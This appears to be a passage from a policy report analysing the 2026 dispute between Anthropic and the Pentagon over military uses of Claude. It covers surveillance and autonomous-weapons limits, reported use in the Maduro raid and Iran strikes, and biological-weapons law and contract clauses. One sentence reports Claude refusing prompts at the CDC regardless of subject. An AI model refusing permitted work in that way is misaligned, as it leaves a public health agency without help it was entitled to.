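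Michael told Pirate Wires that the executive was trying to get classified information and had implied that Anthropic might withdraw its software if it disliked how the military used it. Anthropic called this account false and said its conversations with partners had been routine and technical. The District Court could not tell from the record what the executive had questioned. But nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use before it blacklisted the company. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that she didn't see why a question should upset anyone. She said the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and that she hoped Anthropic was asking how to help the military use it safely.

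The situation Michael feared could arise in several ways. Anthropic might switch Claude off remotely, but it told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government conceded at a hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without permission, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The Daily Wire quotes Tarun Chhabra, a member of Anthropic's national security team, as saying of Russian, Chinese and North Korean misuse, "We catch them. We turn it off." Chhabra was presumably describing services that Anthropic runs itself, not a classified network it cannot reach.

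A refusal that comes from Claude's training is more plausible. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model, but no test covers every situation in a war. An "all lawful uses" clause would not remove this risk, because signing a contract does not retrain the model. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said.

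The supplier might also leave. Wildeford recalls in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Google pulled out of Project Maven, which used AI to help analysts review drone footage, after thousands of Google employees signed a petition in 2018. Analysts lost tools they had been promised, and some programmes had to start again. Wildeford does not defend the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, but thinks the episode left officers with a "justified conviction" that Silicon Valley would desert them when politics made it convenient.

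Amodei's offers to help with a move to another supplier partly address this fear, but a second supplier addresses it better. By September, Michael was saying that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

### Declining to buy, setting terms for everyone, and punishing a refusal

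Almost everyone agrees that the Pentagon may decline to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Amodei accepts this, as does the judge who ruled against the government. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, TheZvi attacks the designation but calls Trump's decision to cancel the contract "perfectly reasonable".

Demanding "all lawful uses" from every supplier, as Hegseth did in his January memorandum, is more controversial. Michael defended the policy on the All-In podcast, saying he wanted to give all the developers "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". He has a point, since a second model is not much of a backup for the first if its maker forbids the task. xAI and Google agreed to the terms, according to The Daily Wire, though a company may accept a condition only because a very large customer insists on it. Rozenshtein and the signatories of the letter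 to Congress would rather have legislators set the limits, and Warren wants meaningful constraints whoever writes them.

Uniform terms also have a drawback for the Pentagon. A developer that knows its model is bad at some task can still give a warning, but it can no longer exclude that task and sell the model for other uses. If it objects strongly enough to refuse the terms, the military loses the model for every use.

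Hegseth and Trump went further and punished Anthropic for declining. Michael justified this in The Daily Wire by saying that Claude might carry a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture and from its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He did not want Lockheed Martin "using their model to design weapons for me". A customer can reasonably ask that of a contractor, but it only supports keeping Claude out of military work, not Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

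CDR Salamander defends the Pentagon by insisting that the courts "cannot force the U.S. military to use an untrusted vendor". The August ruling did not try to do that, and it left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

Administration officials disagreed about the punishment. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic" in early September. A day after his comments appeared, Michael replied that the company was still a supply-chain risk. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill before Congress in July would prohibit designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Anyone who thinks elected legislators should set the limits ought to accept this limit on the government as well.

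### Does Boeing choose where its planes fly?

Michael recalled telling Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." When the military buys planes from Boeing or Lockheed, it decides where to fly them. CDR Salamander makes the same comparison with Northrop Grumman and the B-2 bomber.

On classified networks, Claude is surprisingly like a plane. According to the District Court, a deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. If Claude is like a plane in these ways, Michael's comparison is stronger, but he has much less reason to fear that Anthropic will disable it during an operation.

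The Pentagon depends on Anthropic for the next model. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train and deliver a complete replacement to improve it. That makes the sale more like a continuing service, which the supplier has to keep agreeing to provide. But aircraft makers also supply parts and upgrades for decades, so this is a difference of degree.

A bigger difference is that a bomber's maker tests it for a known purpose, whereas people can use Claude for almost anything. Michael concludes that nobody can list the permitted uses in advance, but Anthropic could just as fairly conclude that it can't vouch for every use. Aircraft makers do specify maximum speeds and loads, and Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is similar, because he thinks the model will fail in that role. An air force may decide to exceed an aircraft's limits at its own risk, and Michael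 could argue that the military may do the same with Claude.

The limit on surveillance is closer to telling the customer where to fly, because Anthropic objected mainly to what the government would be doing. It also had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Michael thought the objection hypocritical. AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet, he told Pirate Wires, "but I can't do that?" An AI company, however, cannot arrest people over what it finds, and a government can. Michael also said that mass surveillance was "not our business", which is less reassuring than he intended because the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data.

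The B-2 comparison is weakest for autonomous weapons, because pilots decide where a B-2 goes, while an autonomous weapon picks its own targets. The accountability argument needs a person whom voters and courts can hold responsible, so its supporters have their own reason to want human oversight. They can answer that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible for it, which is fair if the commander can predict what the weapon will do. That depends on how reliable the model is, and Anthropic based its limit on its claim to know this better than its customer did.

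### Biological weapons

This view is easiest to defend for biological weapons, which elected government has already banned. In that case, Michael raised a good question on the Ruthless podcast when he asked, "If I agree to use your system lawfully, what else do you want?"

His complaint about exceptions, however, is a weak objection to a narrow bioweapons clause, because no lawful operation would use a biological weapon. The Pentagon would have more reason to resist a broad clause, such as a ban on any work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, because it would also prohibit some biodefence. Claude's refusal of prompts at the CDC, whatever their subject, shows that a developer's precautions can obstruct a health agency.

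Under this view, officials and their lawyers would decide which research counts as defence, and Congress would supervise them. Some of that research is likely to be secret. Voters can't punish officials for a programme they have never heard of, so the public would have to rely on the few legislators cleared to know about it.

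## The view that Anthropic's limits were too narrow to count for much

Critics of military AI complain that Anthropic forbade far too little, whereas Michael complained that it forbade too much. Anthropic let the military use Claude to spy on foreigners, help pick bombing targets and attack computer networks, and it kept offering its services to an administration that was threatening it. These critics see the two exceptions as weak evidence that the company is responsible.

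### What the exceptions allowed

The limit on surveillance protects only Americans. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and the government addendum permits it. The limit would not stop an agency from using Claude to assemble the kind of detailed picture of a person's life that worried Amodei, as long as the person was a foreigner. American law makes a similar distinction, but Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology, and people in other countries could fairly reply that the law protects them even less.

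The limit on weapons applies only when no human oversees the killing. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, points to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to produce huge target lists for a human operator to approve. "You've automated, essentially, the targeting element," he says, although such a system "falls outside the narrow strict definition". Asaro accepts that human approval is the kind of supervision campaigners want, but he worries that people come to rely on the list and do little to check whether each target is valid or lawful.

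Anthropic had also loosened its terms for the government further than its civilian policy would suggest. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case over a second designation, made under a different statute from the one at issue in the case Anthropic won in August. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the court documents list "weapons systems design" among the uses Anthropic had opened to the government. Martinez places this before the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful purpose". If that is right, Anthropic had already lifted its ban on designing weapons, at least in part, before the final negotiation.

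Anthropic spoke of its military work openly and with pride. In its complaint, it said Claude could autonomously complete complex software projects for offensive cyber operations, and it repeated Amodei's "strong preference" to keep serving the military. On 5 March, the day after the designation letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the company was "very proud" of its work for the Pentagon, including operational planning. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), called the statement "deeply alarming corporate groveling", though he blamed the administration for creating the situation and allowed that Amodei might be acting rationally. A source told Axios that working with the Pentagon had also caused disquiet among Anthropic's engineers.

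### The Palantir route

Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. Palantir put Claude on a platform cleared for information up to "secret", and by public accounts Claude was the first large language model to run inside classified systems.

Palantir also builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-footage project that Google abandoned. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven now combines data from many sources and suggests combat moves. Palantir added Claude to it in late 2024, and commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations.

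Anthropic's terms still applied, because the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had to accept them. But this arrangement put a contractor between Anthropic and the people using its model. The Anthropic executive who asked about the Maduro raid asked Palantir, not the Pentagon.

### The capture of Maduro

American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The raid involved bombing across the city and killed 83 people, according to Venezuela's defence ministry, as cited in a Guardian report republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this. The Wall Street Journal also mentioned AI-enabled targeting that helped with the bombing of several sites, according to Small Wars Journal's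 *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026).

The court cases have since added evidence for part of the story. Martinez reports that the appeals court described an executive's concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation". The court did not name the operation, but it mentioned the possibility that it was a mission to capture a foreign head of state. Together with Michael's remarks about the raid, this leaves little doubt that Claude was involved, but its role is still unknown. It might have translated intercepted messages or helped choose what to bomb, and only the Journal's unnamed sources suggest a link to the bombing.

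Several news reports cited Anthropic's ban on using Claude for violence, which is in its civilian terms. Neither Michael nor Amodei treated Claude's use in a raid that killed dozens of people as a breach of the military terms. Critics find this more damning than a breach would have been, because it means the rules allowed that use.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The use of Maven in the campaign is well established. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the system with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, has spoken about AI in general. He said AI tools could turn work that used to take hours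 or days "into seconds", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In April he added that "humans are always in the loop", as quoted in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

The details of Claude's role come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the military used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a summary by The Soufan Center (2026). In a Washington Post report reprinted by The News International, three people familiar with the Maven system said that Claude was embedded in it. Two people gave the Post the most specific account, which the blogger Reece (2026) quotes. They said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. These accounts agree fairly well, but the newspapers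 may have spoken to some of the same people. Anthropic told the court only that the Pentagon had "reportedly" used its tools in the attack.

On the first day a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what part Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Amodei seems to assume that the military uses Claude in targeting, which makes his answer the best evidence of this from a named source. *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Iran's government accused the United States in November of using Maven and Claude and demanded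 accountability. The accusation adds little evidence, since Iran has an obvious interest in making it and could have taken it from the newspapers.

Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. But Anthropic had already promised to avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions", so it cannot claim that it supported the campaign only because of the order.

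A lecturer on war at Newcastle University told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. If he is right, the critics have a strong case that AI is already changing war most in an area that Anthropic's exceptions don't cover.

### Did Anthropic choose the cheapest limits?

The critics can infer from this that Anthropic drew its lines where it would lose the least business, and some evidence supports them. Amodei wrote in February that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, and it is easy to sell to a customer when the conditions rule out only uses it says it doesn't want. A ban on helping to select targets would have lost Anthropic much more business, because it would have excluded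 Claude from Maven's main job.

This explains why Anthropic was willing to set the limits, but not why it kept them once the Pentagon objected. By late February, dropping them was the least expensive choice, and Google and xAI were willing to do so. Anthropic refused, and soon told the court that the government's response had put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. It may have expected Hegseth to back down, in which case it was prepared for a smaller loss than the one it faced. Still, a company that cared only about the financial cost would probably have given in.

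### The case for narrow limits

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company can keep a narrow limit. It can define the forbidden use exactly, so both sides know when the customer has broken the limit, and it can afford to lose a contract over it. A broad limit forbids many harmless or popular uses, so the customer keeps asking for exceptions and the company keeps granting them.

Anthropic's record fits this quite well. It relaxed its broad rules on hacking and surveillance for military customers, and apparently the one on weapons design too, but it kept the two narrow limits when faced with an ultimatum.

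But a narrow limit can still be vague. Scientific American considers the definition of an autonomous weapon manageable, but Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco says "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret phrases like those in the surveillance limit. Asaro goes further and argues that asking an AI to look at any mass collection of data is mass surveillance "by simple definition". When officials complained of grey areas, he said that surveillance may be impossible to define in the age of AI, or that officials may want to do the forbidden things without saying so. If surveillance is impossible to define, Anthropic fought for a limit whose meaning it would have had to keep arguing about.

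Amodei's answer about Minab shows an advantage and a weakness of exact limits. He could say the use was within policy without knowing what Claude had done, because the test was whether a human made the decision. He could have given the same answer if that human had spent five seconds deciding. A rule requiring someone to independently verify every target would address the danger better. But Anthropic would have found it much harder to agree on that rule with a customer that hits 1,000 targets in a day, and might well have bargained it away.

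### Giving up the ban on weapons design

The general ban on designing weapons is a good test of both arguments. A critic would say that Anthropic kept the ban for ordinary customers, few of whom design weapons, and relaxed it for one that does so every day. A defender would say that no supplier to a military can keep so broad a rule, because it covers missile interceptors as well as bombs, and the Pentagon designs both lawfully. On this view, relaxing the ban meant Anthropic could save its bargaining power for the two limits it cared about most.

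The defender is right that Anthropic probably couldn't have kept the whole ban. But the argument for narrow limits is also a reason to think it should have kept the part covering biological weapons. "No biological weapons" is easier to define than "no mass surveillance", at least for an openly offensive programme, and the Pentagon could hardly have objected to it in public. Such a clause may have remained without being mentioned publicly, since permission for "weapons systems design" sounds more like missiles than pathogens. Anthropic may also have feared that a third restriction would strengthen Michael's complaint about long lists of them. Even so, the critics are most convincing on this point, because there is no public sign that Anthropic tried to keep such a clause.

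### What a developer afraid of catastrophe would have chosen

A developer that ranked dangers by how many people they could kill would probably not have chosen these two exceptions. It would have started with engineered disease and been slower to permit offensive cyber operations.

One answer is that Amodei also regards tyranny as a catastrophe. In a January essay that the District Court quotes, he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government that wanted to keep power for ever would need to find its opponents and to have a force that would act against them without refusing orders. The two exceptions cover these needs. Amodei's fear of a democracy turning on its own citizens also explains why the surveillance limit protects only Americans. He has said that Anthropic will support all forms of national defence "except those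 which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

This explanation fits Anthropic's choices better than the theory that it picked the limits that required it to give up the least. It fits less well with Amodei's public case against autonomous weapons, which was mostly that they are unreliable. A reliable army of drones would be more useful to a tyrant than a faulty one. If tyranny is the main worry, the limit should remain after the technical problems are fixed, but Amodei has suggested it is temporary.

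Anthropic's defenders could also say that a Pentagon contract is the wrong place to guard against biological attack, because a terrorist would be more likely to use the public version of Claude. Relaxing the military's terms does not weaken that version's weapons ban, training or automatic safeguards. This is a good answer about terrorists, but states ran the largest biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century. If a government laboratory used Claude Gov under an "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic would be relying mainly on the law to prevent weapons work.

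## Does a contract ban on biological weapons add anything to the law?

The law Anthropic would have relied on is fairly strict about biological weapons. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, joined a treaty against them in 1975 and made them a serious crime in 1990. But all three bans allow defensive research, and officials have disagreed since 1969 about how much.

### The renunciation, the treaty and the statute

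On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare and limit its research to defence, such as immunisation. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), the order behind the announcement, dropped the combined term "chemical and biological warfare" and renamed the biological half "The Biological Research Program". It still let researchers study the offensive side of biological agents where necessary to learn what to defend against.

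Before Nixon decided, officials argued about whether defensive research could work without offensive weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a meeting that a defensive programme would include warning devices and immunisation, but no ability to wage biological war. Admiral Vannoy objected that the military would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Kissinger asked whether that made defensive research pointless on its own, and Vannoy agreed. Nixon chose defence only, but Vannoy's argument was made again thirty years later.

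A later president could have reversed Nixon's policy, but the Biological Weapons Convention made that harder. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, so countries could still build and store them.

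Under Article I of the convention, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous pathogen for a peaceful purpose, but only in the amount that purpose requires. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". That part does not mention protective purposes, and the omission later caused trouble.

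The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous offensive programme for years. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a system of declarations and visits to check compliance, which the Bush administration rejected in July 2001. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

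Congress turned the treaty into criminal law through a 1989 act that took effect in May 1990. Section 175(a) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013) allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, which the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* calls the broader prohibition. A person can get up to ten years for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone meant to use it as a weapon.

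Congress defined "for use as a weapon" by purpose. In the current text of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the phrase includes work for anything "other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". The 2001 version had no comma in "protective bona fide research", which suggests research with a protective aim. Congress added the comma in 2002, so genuine research now appears to count as a lawful purpose by itself.

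Section 175 contains no exemption for the government. Congress did include one in a neighbouring section, which bars felons and certain other people from possessing listed pathogens but exempts "any duly authorized United States governmental activity". An official who made a biological weapon could not cite a similar exemption in Section 175. However, the Justice Department decides whom to charge, and it is unlikely to prosecute people for a project that the administration's own lawyers approved.

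### Why "lawful" means more for biology than for drones

The law on autonomous weapons is now roughly where the law on biological weapons was just after Nixon's announcement, but the policy is much looser. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain systems before the military develops and fields them. The general laws of war still apply, including the ban on attacking civilians, but no treaty forbids a weapon because it chooses its own targets.

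A defence secretary could loosen the directive by signing a revision. A president who wanted to make biological weapons lawful would have to withdraw from the convention, which takes three months' notice, and then persuade Congress to repeal a criminal statute, all of which would be very hard to do quietly.

So the "all lawful uses" clause, as written, already excluded biological weapons but left the two disputed uses largely open. A third exception for biological weapons would have been useful only if the Pentagon could use Claude for something that was lawful, or that its lawyers called lawful, but that Anthropic would still consider weapons work.

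### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

Work of this kind has already caused controversy in the United States. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times described three secret projects that American agencies had begun or planned to understand the biological threat from other countries and terrorists. The reporters, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, also covered the projects in their book *Germs*. The National Security Archive, a research library at George Washington University, notes that the article appeared one week before the 11 September attacks, which may help explain why the controversy faded so quickly.

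In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread disease, to learn how well such a weapon would work. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether a terrorist could do the same and whether anybody would notice. The plant made only harmless organisms. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified pathogen that Russian scientists had described and check whether the vaccine given to American troops would protect against it. The Pentagon had not yet done this when the article appeared.

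The Bush administration maintained that all of this was defensive and fully consistent with the treaty. That seems right for Bacchus, since the plant never made a dangerous agent and was meant to answer a good question. The claim is harder to defend for Jefferson, which meant making a pathogen of the kind a weapon-maker might want. But a military that suspects its vaccine might fail has an obvious protective reason to find out, and it needs only a small amount of the pathogen to do so. The treaty's test of types and quantities was written for cases like this.

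Clear Vision is the most legally doubtful of the three. Clinton administration officials had disagreed about whether the bomb broke the treaty. Those who thought it did could point to Article I, which allows agents and toxins for protective purposes but makes no such allowance for weapons. The other side replied that a model built to study a threat was not designed "for hostile purposes", and that this one lacked parts a working bomb would need. Both readings are possible. Article I(2), the provision on weapons, was presumably meant to stop countries from keeping bombs and calling them research, and Vannoy's argument for offensive weapons as test equipment would defeat that aim if taken far enough.

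American criminal law is less strict than Article I(2), the convention's provision on weapons. Since the original act, Congress has applied the purpose test to delivery systems as well as agents, so a replica bomb built for a protective purpose could be legal under section 175 and still breach the convention. Whether a contract limited to "lawful" uses would forbid such a bomb depends on whether the Pentagon's lawyers had section 175 or the convention in mind, and on how they read the convention.

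No court ever ruled on the projects. Critics complained that the United States had left them out of the annual declarations that convention members exchange, and that it would have been alarmed to find another country doing the same things in secret. Former Clinton officials told the Times that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work, which is awkward for anyone who wants elected government to decide what is allowed.

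The Pentagon could have used a model like Claude in any of these projects under an "all lawful uses" clause, as long as its lawyers shared the Bush administration's 2001 view. The clause would stop a general who openly ordered a biological weapon, but not one who ordered a copy of somebody else's weapon to study it.

### What Anthropic's own policy forbids

Anthropic's public rules now go further than the law. Under the current version of its *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November 2026, customers may not "design, synthesize, produce, acquire, operate, test, deploy, or plan the deployment of" biological weapons, their precursors or their delivery mechanisms. They also may not "modify, design, or test biological or chemical agents to adjust or optimize their lethality" or several other dangerous properties, including resistance to medical treatment.

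The ban on modifying agents applies whether or not the customer wants a weapon. A scientist who makes a pathogen harder to treat breaks the rule even if the aim is a better vaccine. Read literally, the rule might even cover weakening a pathogen, which is how some vaccines are made. Anthropic surely did not intend that, but weakening a pathogen also "adjusts" how dangerous it is.

The policy's section on hacking explicitly exempts authorised security research, but its section on weapons has no equivalent exemption for biodefence. Customers can apply for "adjusted safeguards" through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that the new policy treats automatic blocks by these safeguards separately from violations. So a vaccine laboratory could get permission for Claude to answer its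 questions and still be unsure whether the written rules allow the work.

These rules were not in force during the Pentagon dispute. The earlier version, recorded in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, banned customers from synthesising or otherwise developing biological weapons or their precursors, "including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures". It treated such modifications as a way of developing a weapon, whereas the new version bans them separately. Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and said that some drew on misuse in weapons development that it had seen over the past year. Anthropic may therefore believe that it always forbade this work, but the earlier wording left much more room to argue that it did not.

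This makes the concession of early 2026 look smaller. The ban on biological weapons that Anthropic may have been ready to drop for the Pentagon prohibited much the same conduct as the statute. Anthropic would give up a good deal more by dropping the current version.

### Whether a government customer can depart from it

The bans on weapons come under the heading "Universal Usage Standards", which Anthropic says apply to all users. But the policy also allows Anthropic to sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The only condition is that Anthropic considers the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. Any of the bans can be tailored this way, including the one on biological weapons.

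Anthropic already had this power under its *Usage Policy* of June 2024, and at the time it gave a reassuring account of how it was using it. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, for purposes such as fighting human trafficking and warning of possible military action. All other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons". The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's own scale of danger.

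That statement described Anthropic's contracts in 2024 and was not a promise about later ones. The appeals court documents that mention "weapons systems design" suggest that Anthropic has since relaxed the weapons rule for at least some government work. The government addendum is not public, so it is unknown whether Anthropic ever relaxed the part about biology.

Federal agencies that buy Claude through a reseller on Anthropic's ordinary terms must follow the usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance. An agency would need a special contract to be exempt from the ban on biological weapons. Anthropic would probably never agree to a contract that allowed such weapons, and it would be committing a crime if it knowingly joined a conspiracy to make them. But an agency that studies altered pathogens for biodefence has a good reason to ask for an exception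 to the new rule, and Anthropic has a good reason to grant it, though the public would not find out what the exception covered.

Anthropic could fix part of this without publishing any contract. It could add a sentence to the policy listing the bans that no government customer can negotiate away, and put biological weapons on the list.

### A clause that repeats the law

Suppose Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for a third exception. The easiest version to agree on would read something like this: *The customer will not use Claude for any purpose prohibited by the Biological Weapons Convention or by section 175 of Title 18.*

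A contract ban on biological weapons would block no lawful defensive work, and the Pentagon could hardly object to it, but it would add very little to the law. An illegal use already breaches an "all lawful uses" clause, so Anthropic would gain no new right to complain. On a disputed project, the company would still be arguing about what the law means with government lawyers who knew far more about the project.

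A contract ban would add some small protections to existing law. A clause that names the convention would make it harder to argue that only American criminal law applies, which matters for a project like Clear Vision. The clause could also adopt the law as it stood on the day of signing, so that a later repeal or withdrawal from the treaty would not change the contract. And the parties could agree on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Anthropic's public policy now lets it act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version required it to learn of one. The Pentagon would probably resist that standard, because it would let a supplier end the contract on a suspicion.

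Wiblin's argument about a less scrupulous future secretary applies only weakly here, because a secretary willing to break a criminal statute is unlikely to be deterred by a contract. The clause might still help a lawyer or a junior officer who wanted a reason to say no.

### A clause that bans activities

A stronger version would leave purpose out of it: *The customer will not use Claude to make any pathogen more dangerous or harder to treat, or to design or test a means of spreading one, whatever the reason.*

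This is close to Anthropic's current public policy, and it would add a lot to the law. Officials who used Claude to help alter a pathogen would be in breach whatever their intentions, so nobody would have to decide whether a secret project was really defensive. The restriction would also give some protection against accidents, which can happen as easily in a defensive laboratory as in an offensive one.

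The drawback of the ban is that it would stop some defensive work. Of the 2001 projects, it would have ruled out Clear Vision, which was the most dubious, but also Jefferson, which had a much better justification. It would probably have allowed Bacchus, because the plant made nothing dangerous, even though the project showed how easily someone could build such a plant, which was fairly sensitive information. So the ban does not separate good projects from bad ones very well. It would also prevent the use of Claude to study whether detectors and treatments would work against an altered disease, at a time when other countries and terrorists may be using AI to alter one.

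Michael's complaint about exceptions would have some merit here. A health emergency could require research that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed, and the Pentagon would have to ask Anthropic for permission.

Anthropic could narrow the ban by allowing computer analysis of existing pathogens and forbidding help with creating new ones. That would allow much of the work on vaccines and detection but still exclude Jefferson. The boundary would take some skill to draw, because predicting how a disease might change helps both people who want to prevent the change and people who want to cause it.

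### A clause that requires outside review

The remaining option is to let the dangerous work go ahead only after somebody other than the people running it has looked at it: *The customer will not use Claude for the activities listed above until an independent panel, with the necessary security clearances, has confirmed in writing that the work is defensive and that no safer method would answer the question.*

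Review by an outside panel deals most directly with the weakness that the 2001 projects exposed. Whether the work is legal depends on its purpose, and the agency that wants to do the work judges that purpose. The Pentagon already reviews its own programmes for compliance with treaties, but a department's lawyers have some incentive to approve what the department wants. An outside panel could have approved Bacchus quickly, asked Jefferson's planners how much of the pathogen they needed, and pressed the CIA on why a computer model or a less complete replica could not replace Clear Vision's bomb.

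Anthropic should not sit on the panel. It has no special knowledge of which defensive research the country needs, and Michael would have been right to object to a software company approving military laboratories. Anthropic could still give the panel useful evidence about Claude, such as whether the model tends to make serious mistakes in this kind of work.

The federal smallpox law is a precedent. It makes it a crime for anyone to produce, possess or use the virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, so a Pentagon laboratory that wants to work with smallpox needs another department's approval. A contract could likewise name the health secretary, or a panel the secretary appoints, as the reviewer. The review would not be fully independent, since both secretaries serve the same president, but a second set of officials would know about the project and have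 to sign their approval.

Review would block less defensive work than a flat ban, but it would still delay some. During an outbreak, the contract could let urgent research begin at once, with the panel reporting within a few weeks. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an agency that did not want outsiders to know about a project could leave Claude out of it. The clause would then keep the model away from the work without bringing any scrutiny to it.

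The Pentagon would also have more reason to refuse this clause than the one that repeats the law. It would have to accept a new procedure to get a software licence, and Michael had objected to companies adding policies "above and beyond" what Congress had passed. He could fairly say that if outside review of biodefence is a good idea, Congress should require it whichever model the laboratory uses. That is probably the best approach. Until Congress acts, the best clause to ask for is one that requires review of a short list of activities. A developer that couldn't get it would lose little by settling for the clause that repeats the law.

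## Can a developer detect or stop a forbidden military use?

Even a well-drafted clause on biological weapons can be enforced only if somebody notices a breach. In paragraph 79 of its complaint, Anthropic said that its usage policy does not give it "any special capabilities to control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations. This was a good answer to the charge that Anthropic might interfere with the military, but it also means that Anthropic had very little way of finding out whether the Pentagon was respecting the two exceptions.

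A developer can enforce a written limit by ending the contract, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, or controlling the computers that run the model. Anthropic can use all of these on its commercial service. On a classified network, it loses some of them, and the customer controls much of the rest.

### Ending the contract

A developer's usual remedy for a breach is to end the contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which announced OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, says the company could do so if the government broke the terms, though it did not expect that. A supplier might also sue for damages, but Anthropic would struggle to put a dollar value on a forbidden use of Claude. Its main leverage is withholding the next model, because the copy already on the Pentagon's network would keep working until officials removed it.

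Anthropic still has the right to terminate the contract when its models are used on a classified network, but it would rarely have the evidence to do so. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have to learn of a breach from a news report, a contractor such as Palantir, or an employee with a security clearance, who could not repeat classified information in public.

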